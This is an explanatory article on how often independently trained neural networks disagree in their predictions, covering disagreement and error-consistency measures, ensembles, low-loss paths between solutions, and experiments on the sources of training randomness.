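# Prediction disagreement between independently trained neural networks

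## What disagreement between two training runs is and how it is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. Two networks of the same design, trained by the same procedure on the same examples, usually reach nearly the same accuracy on new inputs, but they label some of those inputs differently. Prediction disagreement is the share of new inputs on which their labels differ.

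Two runs can disagree on a large share of inputs even when their accuracy is nearly the same. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the image classifier ResNet-v2-50 ten times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between runs, but two of these networks gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images on average.

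### What differs between two runs

A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, ending in one trained network. Chance enters it in four places:

- Starting weights: training begins from random numbers, and each run draws its own.
- Data order: the procedure works through the examples in small batches, adjusts the weights after every batch, and reshuffles the examples for each pass.
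- Data augmentation: many procedures crop, shift or mirror the training images at random, so no two runs see quite the same pictures.
- Hardware arithmetic: graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many units and may add up the parts in a different order each time. Computers round intermediate results, so the totals differ in their last digits, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference.

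The random seed fixes the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation. Two runs with the same seed can still diverge on a GPU because the seed does not control the hardware arithmetic.

For each input, a trained classifier gives every class a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. A picture might get 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". Most measurements of disagreement use only this label.

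### Error, disagreement and the range between them

The disagreement rate between two networks is the share of inputs on which their predicted labels differ. It is calculated like test error, the share of test inputs on which a network's label differs from the true one, but with the second network's labels in place of the true ones, so it can be measured on unlabeled data. Researchers call it churn when studying deployed systems and often call it diversity when studying how to combine networks.

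Less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs, so a disagreement rate of 5% is low for two networks that each err on 40% of inputs and high for two that each err on 3%. The disagreement-to-error ratio adjusts for this by dividing the disagreement rate by the average test error of the two networks. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines the ratio for a whole population of runs, as the expected disagreement between two randomly drawn networks divided by the expected error of one.

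Two networks with the same test error *e* can disagree on at most a fraction 2*e* of inputs. They agree wherever both are right, because each input has only one right answer. Every disagreement therefore falls on an input where at least one of them is wrong, and the share of such inputs cannot exceed the sum of the two errors. Disagreement reaches 2*e* only if the networks never err on the same input, and it is zero if they make the same mistakes with the same wrong labels. If their errors differ, some disagreement is unavoidable, so networks that err on 10% and 12% of inputs must disagree on at least 2%. Accuracy thus sets a range for disagreement but does not determine where in that range a pair will fall. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who prove the upper bound, conclude that churn has to be measured separately.

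A useful mark within the range is the disagreement rate of two networks whose mistakes are unrelated. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive it for networks with accuracies *a* and *b* on a task with *C* classes. They assume that the two networks err independently of each other, and that a network in error picks each of the *C* − 1 wrong labels equally often. Disagreement then arises in three ways:

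- The first network is right and the second wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *b*).
- The second is right and the first wrong, with probability *b*(1 − *a*).
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and their labels differ. Whatever wrong label the first network picked, *C* − 2 of the *C* − 1 wrong labels open to the second are different from it.

The sum is the independent-errors value:

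*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(*C* − 2)/(*C* − 1)

For two ten-class networks that are each 90% accurate, this gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 × 8/9, or 18.9%, within a possible range of 0 to 20%. When both networks have the same error rate *e*, the formula simplifies to 2*e* − *e*²*C*/(*C* − 1), so for accurate networks the result is always slightly below the maximum of 2*e*. Fort and colleagues plot this value as an upper limit, but networks whose errors overlapped less than chance would predict would exceed it.

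Suppose the two 90%-accurate networks disagree on 10% of inputs, so the ratio of disagreement to error is 1. Their mistakes must then overlap considerably. If *m* is the share of inputs that both get wrong, exactly one network is wrong on 2(0.10 − *m*) of inputs, and they disagree on all of those. That share cannot exceed the total disagreement of 10%, so *m* must be at least 5%. At least half of each network's mistakes therefore fall on inputs the other also gets wrong, compared with a tenth if the mistakes were unrelated. Disagreement near zero would mean that the two training runs produced almost the same labels on the test inputs. If disagreement were near 18.9%, knowing where one network fails would be almost no help in predicting where the other does.

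The ImageNet networks had a test error of 24%, so their maximum possible disagreement is 48% and their independent-errors value is 42.2%. The observed disagreement was 15.2%, or 0.63 times the test error, which is low in the possible range. Any pair should fall somewhat below the independent-errors value, because the assumptions behind it never hold exactly. Blurred or mislabelled photographs are hard for every network, and a network that misclassifies a wolf is more likely to answer "husky" than "teapot". Both effects reduce disagreement, so the informative quantity is how far below the independent-errors value a pair falls.

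Any measured disagreement rate also has sampling error. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test inputs and 1.5 percentage points on 400.

### Looking below the label

Comparing only each model's most probable label discards the other information in the probabilities, which can be misleading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give the example of two models that output (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) for two classes. These models predict different labels even though their probabilities are almost the same. Models that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) predict the same label, even though one is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing.

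Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore introduced surrogate churn. One divides each network's probabilities by the largest among them, so that its top class scores 1, and raises the scores to a power α. The surrogate churn on an input is half the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the two networks' scores:

½ Σₖ | (*p*ₖ / max *p*)^α − (*q*ₖ / max *q*)^α |

where *p* and *q* are the two lists of probabilities. The average over inputs is the measure. As α grows, every score below 1 shrinks towards zero, only the top classes remain, and surrogate churn turns into the ordinary disagreement rate.

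Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory, compares the two networks' lists of output probabilities, *p* and *q*, with their average, *m*. The first network's distance from the average is Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ), the second's is the same with *q* in place of *p*, and the divergence is the mean of the two. It is 0 for identical outputs and at most ln 2, about 0.69, for two networks. It extends to larger groups, and Fort and colleagues use it on sets of five.

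For the two pairs of outputs above, the formulas give:

| Outputs | Labels | Surrogate churn, α = 1 | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) | differ | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) | agree | 0.48 | 0.19 |

These measures help to check whether disagreement between runs comes mostly from near-ties between classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a surrogate churn of 6.4% (α = 1) and a disagreement rate of 5.7%. If most disagreements were near-ties, each would have added only a few hundredths to the surrogate churn, and the total should have been far lower. On ImageNet they report 35.0% compared with 15.2%, but this is weaker evidence because small differences over many unlikely labels add up when there are a thousand classes, and surrogate churn at α = 1 is not a proportion. Fort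 and colleagues also tried distances between probabilities, reached the same conclusions as with the disagreement rate, and kept the disagreement rate because it is simpler.

### Correcting for chance

Two accurate networks agree on most inputs simply because both are mostly right. Error consistency removes this part of the agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with human observers, and it uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. The overlap expected by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which for two 90%-accurate networks is 0.82. Error consistency, written κ, is then

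κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Errors coincide as often as expected by chance when κ is 0, more often when κ is positive, and less often when κ is negative.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) models one classifier as copying the other's response with some probability and otherwise responding independently. If the two have equal accuracy, κ equals the copying probability. This interpretation fails when their accuracies differ, because the difference itself caps the values κ can take. Two runs that differ only in their seed have nearly equal accuracy, so the interpretation approximately holds for them. However, κ also becomes unstable near perfect accuracy, where there are few errors to compare, and this problem can still affect such runs. Even with 400 trials, the paper's simulated 95% confidence intervals span about 0.2.

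Goel and colleagues object that error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. For the pair of 90%-accurate networks with 10% disagreement, κ therefore depends on which wrong labels they give. If they always give the same wrong label when both are wrong, they share mistakes on 5% of inputs and κ is 0.44. If they always give different wrong labels, they share mistakes on 10% of inputs and κ is 1, the maximum, even though they disagree on every image they get wrong.

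Goel and colleagues instead propose chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, which counts such cases as disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities, measuring agreement as the chance that two answers would match if each model drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For labels without probabilities and a fixed number of options, the measure reduces to one minus the ratio of the disagreement rate to the independent-errors value. For the example pair, that is 1 − 10/18.9, or 0.47.

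Language models commonly draw their answers at random, so a single model can disagree with itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, sorts problems into sets by difficulty using a model's sampled responses and compares the sets. With 32 responses, the sets from two evaluations of the same trained model had a Jaccard similarity (members in common divided by members of either set) of 0.798, compared with 0.751 across models trained with different seeds. About 81% of the apparent effect of the seed would thus have shown up without any retraining. With 128 responses the share was about 74%, though that figure comes from one pair of seeds. Measurements on models that sample their answers therefore need the model's disagreement with itself as a baseline, while measurements on classifiers that report their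 top label do not.

### Calibration and two kinds of ensemble

A network's probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with confidence *q* are right a share *q* of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example in which a model assigns its top class a probability of 0.7 on each of ten inputs. The model is calibrated at that level if seven of the ten predictions are correct, but overconfident if four are. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size.

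This version covers only the top class. A stricter one, class-wise calibration, covers every entry in the list, so a fifth of all inputs that get 0.2 for "cat" must be cats, even where "cat" was never the predicted label. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) uses a condition of this broader kind to connect disagreement with test error. It also summarizes earlier work, describing single networks as usually overconfident and groups of separately trained networks as close to calibrated. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found newer families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

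Such a group of networks is an ensemble, and there are two common ways to combine its members' predictions. A deep ensemble usually averages the members' probabilities. A vote-counting ensemble counts each member's top label as one vote and reports each class's share of the votes. The two methods can favor different classes. Suppose three networks output (0.55, 0.45), (0.55, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.90). The first class wins the vote two to one, but the second class has the higher average probability, 0.60 to 0.40.

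Disagreement depends more directly on vote shares than on averaged probabilities. If 70% of all possible runs label an input "cat" and 30% label it "dog", two new runs will disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Averaged probabilities do not determine that number, because three networks that all favor "cat" with low confidence can have the same average as three confident networks that predict different labels.

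### Why the rate is a lower bound

When two runs with the same data and training procedure label an input differently, its label depends on the random seed or on rounding error. In this sense, disagreement measures underspecification, which means that many different functions do equally well on the data used to train and select a model.

Two runs can agree on an answer that the data did not determine. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that a deterministic training procedure yields zero churn however inaccurate its networks are. Fixing every random choice removes the disagreement but adds no information about the right labels. Even when the seed varies, runs can agree because they share a training procedure, which favours some functions over others that fit the examples equally well. Changing the seed only samples from the functions that the procedure reaches.

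Fort and colleagues constructed a path between the weights of two separately trained networks along which the training loss stayed low. Accuracy remained fairly constant along the path, while the predictions changed substantially. This is some evidence that there are other functions about as accurate as the two trained networks that neither run reached. Another seed might have reached some of them, so the experiment does not show how much a comparison of seeds misses.

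Theory does not predict how much two training runs will disagree, so for the networks in common use, researchers have had to train both and compare them. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) reviews earlier work on the similarity of trained networks, including work on low-loss paths, and finds that it gives neither conditions nor rates for agreement between the predictions of independently trained models.

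## Direct comparison: networks from different starting weights compute different functions

Fort and colleagues compared separately trained networks in 2019 to find out why deep ensembles work so well. Deep ensembles outperform practical approximations of Bayesian neural networks, especially on data unlike the training set. In theory, a Bayesian neural network should do better, because it keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting and so can represent the uncertainty that the data leave. Fort and colleagues suspected that the approximations cover only the area around one solution, while separate training runs reach different modes. A mode here is a distinct function, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs count as one mode.

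Testing this took two comparisons: separate runs with each other, and each run with networks sampled from its own neighbourhood in weight space.

### Weights and predictions in separate runs

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 and three image classifiers: a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and the deeper ResNet20v1 with 90%. Fort and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with ResNet20v1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and with ResNet50v2 on ImageNet.

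The study compared functions by their disagreement rate and weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) from the same run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Across runs, the weight vectors were almost at right angles and the predictions differed far more. All pairs of finished networks were about equally dissimilar, so the networks did not fall into groups.

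The evidence that the networks compute different functions comes from their predictions. The right angles between their weight vectors are weak evidence by themselves, because two long lists of random numbers are nearly always close to orthogonal, and reordering a network's units changes its weight vector without changing its outputs.

Fort and colleagues also plotted the predictions using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. They joined each checkpoint's class probabilities on a set of examples into one long vector, which t-SNE turned into a point. Checkpoints from three runs of the small network formed three separate clusters. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and distorts larger distances, so it can make a moderate separation look like a wide gap. Successive checkpoints of one run also share most of their training, so they would cluster even if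 the runs ended fairly close to each other. The disagreement rates are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on how t-SNE arranges the points.

A disagreement rate does not show why two networks differ. If one network labels a picture "ship" and another labels it "airplane", the first might be relying on the blue background and the second on the outline, or both might be using the same features but weighing them slightly differently.

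### Sampling around a single solution

Fort and colleagues sampled new networks around a trained one in four ways:

- Random directions: they moved the weights different distances along a randomly chosen direction, and repeated this for many directions.
- Dropout: they switched off a random share of the trained network's units.
- Diagonal Gaussian: they recorded the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last training steps, then drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with those values.
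- Low-rank Gaussian: they used the same means but varied the weights together, along the few directions in which the weight vector had recently moved most.

Because less accurate networks can disagree more, Fort and colleagues plotted each sampled network's accuracy against its disagreement with the original, divided by the sampled network's error. The independent-errors value served as the upper reference curve. For the lower one they imagined taking the labels of a network with accuracy *a*₀ and changing each with probability *p* to one of the other *C* − 1 labels at random. A right label survives with probability 1 − *p*, and a wrong label becomes right with probability *p*/(*C* − 1), so the new accuracy is

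*a* = *a*₀(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*₀)*p*/(*C* − 1)

The disagreement rate is *p* itself, and solving for it gives

*p* = (*C* − 1)(*a*₀ − *a*)/(*Ca*₀ − 1)

If randomly switching some of a ten-class network's predictions to other classes lowers its accuracy from 90% to 85%, the new predictions disagree with the original ones on 5.6% of inputs. A separate network with 85% accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to the original network's, would disagree with it on 23.3%.

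The sampled networks became less accurate as their disagreement increased. Separately trained networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement on every dataset, though they stayed below the upper curve. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks, so the weakness of the small networks is unlikely to explain the result. However, the largest network in the study, ResNet50v2, is small by current standards.

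The sampled networks also changed wrong labels more often than right ones. Fort and colleagues fit these changes more closely by letting right labels change with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability *p*^*e*. For ResNet20v1 on CIFAR-100, the best value of *e* was 0.22. In this fitted model, a disturbance that changes 5% of the right labels changes about half of the wrong ones. Much of the disagreement near a solution therefore comes from inputs that the network already gets wrong.

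Another sampling method, cyclical stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, repeatedly raises the learning rate (the size of the training steps) so that one run can leave a solution and find another. Fort and colleagues ran it with a ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. In four experiments per method, separate runs still gave significantly more diverse predictions than the cyclical method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

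The difference was also large when Fort and colleagues showed networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so every label is wrong and accuracy sets no limit on disagreement. They took five networks from each source and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
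|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints within one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian samples | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian samples | 0.034 |

The divergence between separate runs was 2.5 times that between checkpoints of one run and 11 times that between diagonal Gaussian samples. These ratios are safer to use than the values themselves, because Fort and colleagues call the measure an average but their printed formula adds up the five networks' distances without dividing by five.

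They then tested whether local samples improve an ensemble. With the medium network on CIFAR-10, they averaged predictions over ten samples around one solution, over separate runs, and over samples around each of several runs. Local sampling helped, separate runs helped more, and combining the two worked best. On ImageNet, sampling along random directions also added to the benefit of separate runs.

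The samples around one solution must compute meaningfully different functions, because averaging identical functions would change nothing. Under the strict definition, every sample that changes any output is a new mode. The experiments therefore support a difference of degree, in which functions near one solution are much more alike than functions from separate runs.

### Low-loss paths

Averaging the weights of two trained networks in different proportions traces a straight line between them in weight space. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found that networks along this line perform badly. With the classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% at the midpoint, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, the worst errors were 80% and 66%. Each run therefore seems to end in its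 own region of low loss, with higher loss in between.

However, Garipov and colleagues found that a path with a single bend can avoid the region of high loss. They kept the two trained networks fixed as endpoints and used a third set of weights as the bend. At each step they picked a random position on the path, computed the loss of the network there, and adjusted the bend to reduce it. Afterwards the training loss and test error were nearly constant along the path. Two searches between the same VGG-16 endpoints, which were 50 units apart, found different paths, with bends 29.6 units apart.

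Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks between two solutions, moved each one at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and inserted more networks wherever the loss was still high. Along the resulting paths, the test error of their deep networks rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the solutions belong to one connected region of low loss. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the paths to multi-dimensional regions that connect many separately trained networks.

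Networks trained from different starting weights make different predictions, so the runs do not all find essentially the same solution. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of test images misclassified by two of their deep networks overlapped by at most 70%. If this means that two equally accurate networks share at most 70% of their mistakes, then at least 30% of each network's mistakes are on images the other gets right, and their disagreement rate is at least 0.6 times their error rate. Garipov and colleagues report that two separately trained ResNet-164 networks with an error rate of about 21.5% on CIFAR-100 gave different labels to 19.97% of test images. This is 0.93 times their error rate and about half the 38.3% disagreement expected if their errors were independent.

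Predictions also change along the path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the outputs of one endpoint with those of a network further along. The pair's error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along, and from four tenths onwards it was as low as the error of the two endpoints combined. Averaging networks that make identical predictions cannot reduce error, so the networks on the path must have made different predictions. Fort and colleagues measured the change in predictions directly on their own low-loss path.

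Loss is an average over examples, so it can stay the same while a network's predictions improve on some images and get worse on others. Low training loss also constrains the outputs mainly on the training images, and they can vary more on new ones. Equal loss therefore does not show that two networks compute the same function.

Garipov and colleagues also found considerable disagreement between networks saved from a single training run. They trained a network for most of the usual time, then raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two to four epochs and saved a copy at each low point. Two copies disagreed on 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, which is 73% of the rate for separate runs. Individually, the copies were only slightly less accurate than networks from separate runs, at 78.0% compared with 78.5%. The similarity between networks from one run therefore depends heavily on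 how they are sampled.

### Reordering the hidden units

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, has about 10^55109 such reorderings (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). Two runs could therefore learn identical functions but store the same features in different units. Averaging their weights would then combine unrelated features and produce a bad network.

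This suggests an objection to the picture of separate valleys. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the barriers between solutions would probably disappear if the units were suitably reordered. The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between two networks, minus the average loss of the two networks. If the barrier is near zero, the networks lie in the same basin, a region of weight space whose points can be joined by straight lines of low loss. The formal conjecture, which *REPAIR* (2022) reproduces, covers only sufficiently wide networks, those with enough units per layer.

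Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways of finding such a reordering. The fastest, which needs no data, goes through the layers one at a time, matches the units of one network to those of the other so that their weights are as similar as possible, and repeats until the matching stops changing. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNet20 networks that were much wider than usual, but not for those of normal width. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

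Reordering does not reduce disagreement, because it leaves every output unchanged. If networks A and B disagree on 20% of images, A and the reordered B disagree on the same 20%. Even if the conjecture held for all networks, separate runs would still compute functions that are just as different. The conjecture does, however, undermine the assumption that different functions must lie in different basins.

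Ainsworth and colleagues also found that on MNIST, interpolating between the weights of two aligned networks produced a network with lower test loss than either. If every network on the line between the two computed the same function, they would all have the same test loss, so networks within a single basin can compute different functions.

Support for the conjecture is mixed. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports notable barriers between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that training with a high learning rate finds genuinely diverse solutions. These results cannot disprove the conjecture, because there are too many reorderings to check and a better one may exist. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training did not produce them. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions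 Form a Star Domain?* (2024) notes that theory supports the conjecture only in limited settings.

Later theoretical work has used simple networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, up to reordering, all zero-loss solutions are connected in a family of linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The connecting paths need not be straight, so this is weaker than lying in one basin.

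Connecting more than two networks is harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) finds that existing evidence supports only pairwise alignment, in which a network may need a different reordering for each network it is aligned with. A single basin for all runs would require one reordering per network that works with all the others. The paper also shows that the barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which is first evidence that such reorderings might be possible.

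### Ensembles confined to one basin

If one basin contains many functions, an ensemble drawn from it might perform as well as one from separate training runs. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested this with ensembles of five networks. To check whether the members shared a basin, they averaged all five sets of weights in random proportions and measured the resulting network's accuracy. When the members were ResNet20s trained separately on CIFAR-100, the averaged network's accuracy was 68 percentage points below their own. Reordering the units to align every member with one reference network still left a gap of 45 points, and aligning all five together left 41.

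Lion and colleagues therefore built ensembles whose networks stayed in one basin from the start. The simplest version continued a single run at a constant learning rate and saved a network at regular intervals. A better version relied on an earlier finding that runs branching from a common point usually end in the same basin if they branch late enough. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 for the first 40 of 190 epochs, then continued it five times with different data orders. Averaging the weights of these five networks no longer reduced accuracy.

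On CIFAR-10, the branched ensemble's 94.17% accuracy nearly matched an ordinary ensemble's 94.43%. It trailed by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 3.0 points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The version that continued a single run did worse than the branched one on all three datasets.

They then used distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. For each member of an ordinary ensemble, they went back to the shared early network and trained it mainly to imitate that member, with a smaller weight on the true labels. The resulting networks remained in one basin, and the ensemble came within 0.6 points of the ordinary one on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in percent:

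| Five ResNet20 networks | CIFAR-100: average member | CIFAR-100: ensemble | Tiny ImageNet: average member | Tiny ImageNet: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 73.44 | 78.15 | 55.36 | 62.85 |
| One basin | 73.53 | 75.92 | 55.80 | 59.83 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.33 | 77.56 | 58.69 | 62.61 |
| Separate runs, with distillation | 75.20 | 78.42 | 58.65 | 63.29 |

Distillation also made the individual networks more accurate. On CIFAR-100, combining the one-basin networks raised accuracy 2.4 points above their average without distillation and 2.2 points above it with distillation. The ensemble caught up because its members improved, and there is no sign that they complemented each other better.

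Lion and colleagues also applied distillation to separate runs, to check whether it improves ensembles in general. The ensemble's accuracy rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%, so they concluded that a general benefit was unlikely to explain the one-basin result. This control also makes the comparison fairer, because the members of the two distilled ensembles are almost equally accurate. Combining the networks added 3.2 points for separate runs and 2.2 for one basin, so separate runs still gave more useful variety. The gap in accuracy between the two ensembles was 0.9 points, down from 2.2 without distillation.

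The remaining gap was larger for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-100, their ordinary ensemble reached 59.88%, the one-basin ensemble 57.81%, and the distilled ensemble 58.70%, so distillation recovered less than half of the difference.

Lion and colleagues argue that their findings are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, who sampled only after training had finished, when the surrounding functions were already similar. Branching early in training reaches more of the basin, and training networks within the basin to imitate networks from other basins improves the ensemble further. A basin can therefore contain more variety than sampling around a finished network finds, although ordinary training within the basin produced less variety than separate runs.

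The branched networks also show that networks can learn different functions even from the same starting weights. All five shared their starting weights and first 40 epochs, yet averaging their predictions still raised accuracy, so the randomness in the remaining epochs was enough to make them differ.

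## Controlled experiments: which sources of randomness cause the disagreement

Networks that start from the same weights can still learn different functions, as the branched networks of Lion and colleagues did. To separate the causes of disagreement, researchers hold some of the random choices in training fixed, vary the others, and measure how much the resulting networks disagree.

Such experiments need careful reading because the effects of different sources can overlap. Suppose runs disagree on 8% of inputs when everything varies. If each source contributed a separate part of the 8%, fixing one source would remove its part. But if any source alone could produce the full 8%, fixing one would change nothing as long as another still varied. Fixing a source can therefore have little effect on disagreement even if varying only that source would produce most of it.

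### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times per setting, and accuracy was about 91.7% in every setting. To fix the data order, they prepared and stored the batches of augmented images for all epochs in advance, so every run used the same images in the same order.

| Processor | Held fixed | Still varying | Disagreement rate |
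|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Nothing | Starting weights, data order and augmentation | 7.96% |
| CPU | Data order and augmentation | Starting weights | 7.87% |
| CPU | Starting weights | Data order and augmentation | 5.74% |
| CPU | Both | Nothing | 0% |
| GPU | Both | Hardware arithmetic | 3.7% |

When all sources of randomness varied, the disagreement rate was 7.96%. Varying only the starting weights produced almost as much, so fixing data order and augmentation hardly reduced disagreement. Varying only data order and augmentation produced 5.74%. The two separate rates add up to 13.6%, far more than 7.96%, so the effects of these sources overlap.

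The weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps on the GPU but were still identical after 10,000 steps on the CPU, so only hardware arithmetic can explain the remaining 3.7%. Fort and colleagues also found that identical runs made different predictions on a GPU, but always learned the same function on a TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, however, list TPUs among the platforms where identical runs can differ.

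GPU users can avoid some of the variation by accepting slower computation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines. Its rounding differences changed the output of one operation by 0.003%, and switching them off slowed the library by about 15%.

### Starting weights against data order

Fort and colleagues tested how much starting weights and data order each contribute to disagreement. Both contributed, but starting weights mattered more. Data order became more important at higher learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. Jordan (2023) notes in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that the learning rate in Fort and colleagues' test was below the optimum, so the ranking may not hold for well-tuned training.

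Other studies found that starting weights and data order matter about equally. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of randomness changes a model's score on five tasks, including image classification, language and a problem from immunology. They describe the effect of starting weights as "on par" with that of data order, and generally less than half that of resampling the training data. Jordan cites this study as finding a larger effect for data order, but that does not match their description. For fine-tuning language models, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that Dodge and colleagues (2020) also found equal contributions.

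The studies conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. Bouthillier et al. and Dodge et al. studied variation in performance, whereas Fort et al. and Bhojanapalli et al. compared individual predictions. A source of randomness can change many predictions while hardly affecting overall performance.

### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen proposed an explanation under which the ranking of the sources of randomness matters little. They varied one source at a time and held the others fixed, including the hardware arithmetic. Their main experiment trained ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, with 100 runs per setting, and reached about 90% accuracy.

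They also changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest possible amount, moving it to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). Everything else stayed the same.

| What varied | Disagreement rate | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 10.6% | 1.81 |
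| Data augmentation | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Hardware arithmetic | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of these | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Changing a single bit had almost the same effect as changing every source of randomness. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but the final accuracies were close, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

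Summers and Dinneen conclude that the instability of training determines the amount of variation. Any source that alters the weights changes them by at least one bit, and training then magnifies the change. This would explain why the effects of different sources are not additive, because once one small change has made two runs diverge fully, a second source can add little variation.

The result held for several other networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a one-bit change produced 4.7% disagreement, compared with 4.8% from varying all sources of randomness together. The corresponding rates were 20.6% and 20.7% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and 17.7% and 17.4% for a small recurrent language model. On the easy digit images of MNIST, however, the one-bit change produced only 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% from all sources together.

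In linear models, which have no hidden layers, changing one bit altered none of the test predictions, and the weights stayed extremely close to those of the unchanged run throughout training. This is partly because their training loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which two runs could end up. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the 3.7% disagreement that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured for hardware arithmetic. Rounding differences caused less than half of the full disagreement in their experiment, but nearly all of it in Summers and Dinneen's.

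### Short and long training

Jordan repeated the work of Summers and Dinneen on CIFAR-10 and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. After one epoch, varying only one of starting weights, data order and augmentation produced 25–40% less variance in test accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources did. Even with 4,000 runs per setting, that difference was not statistically significant.

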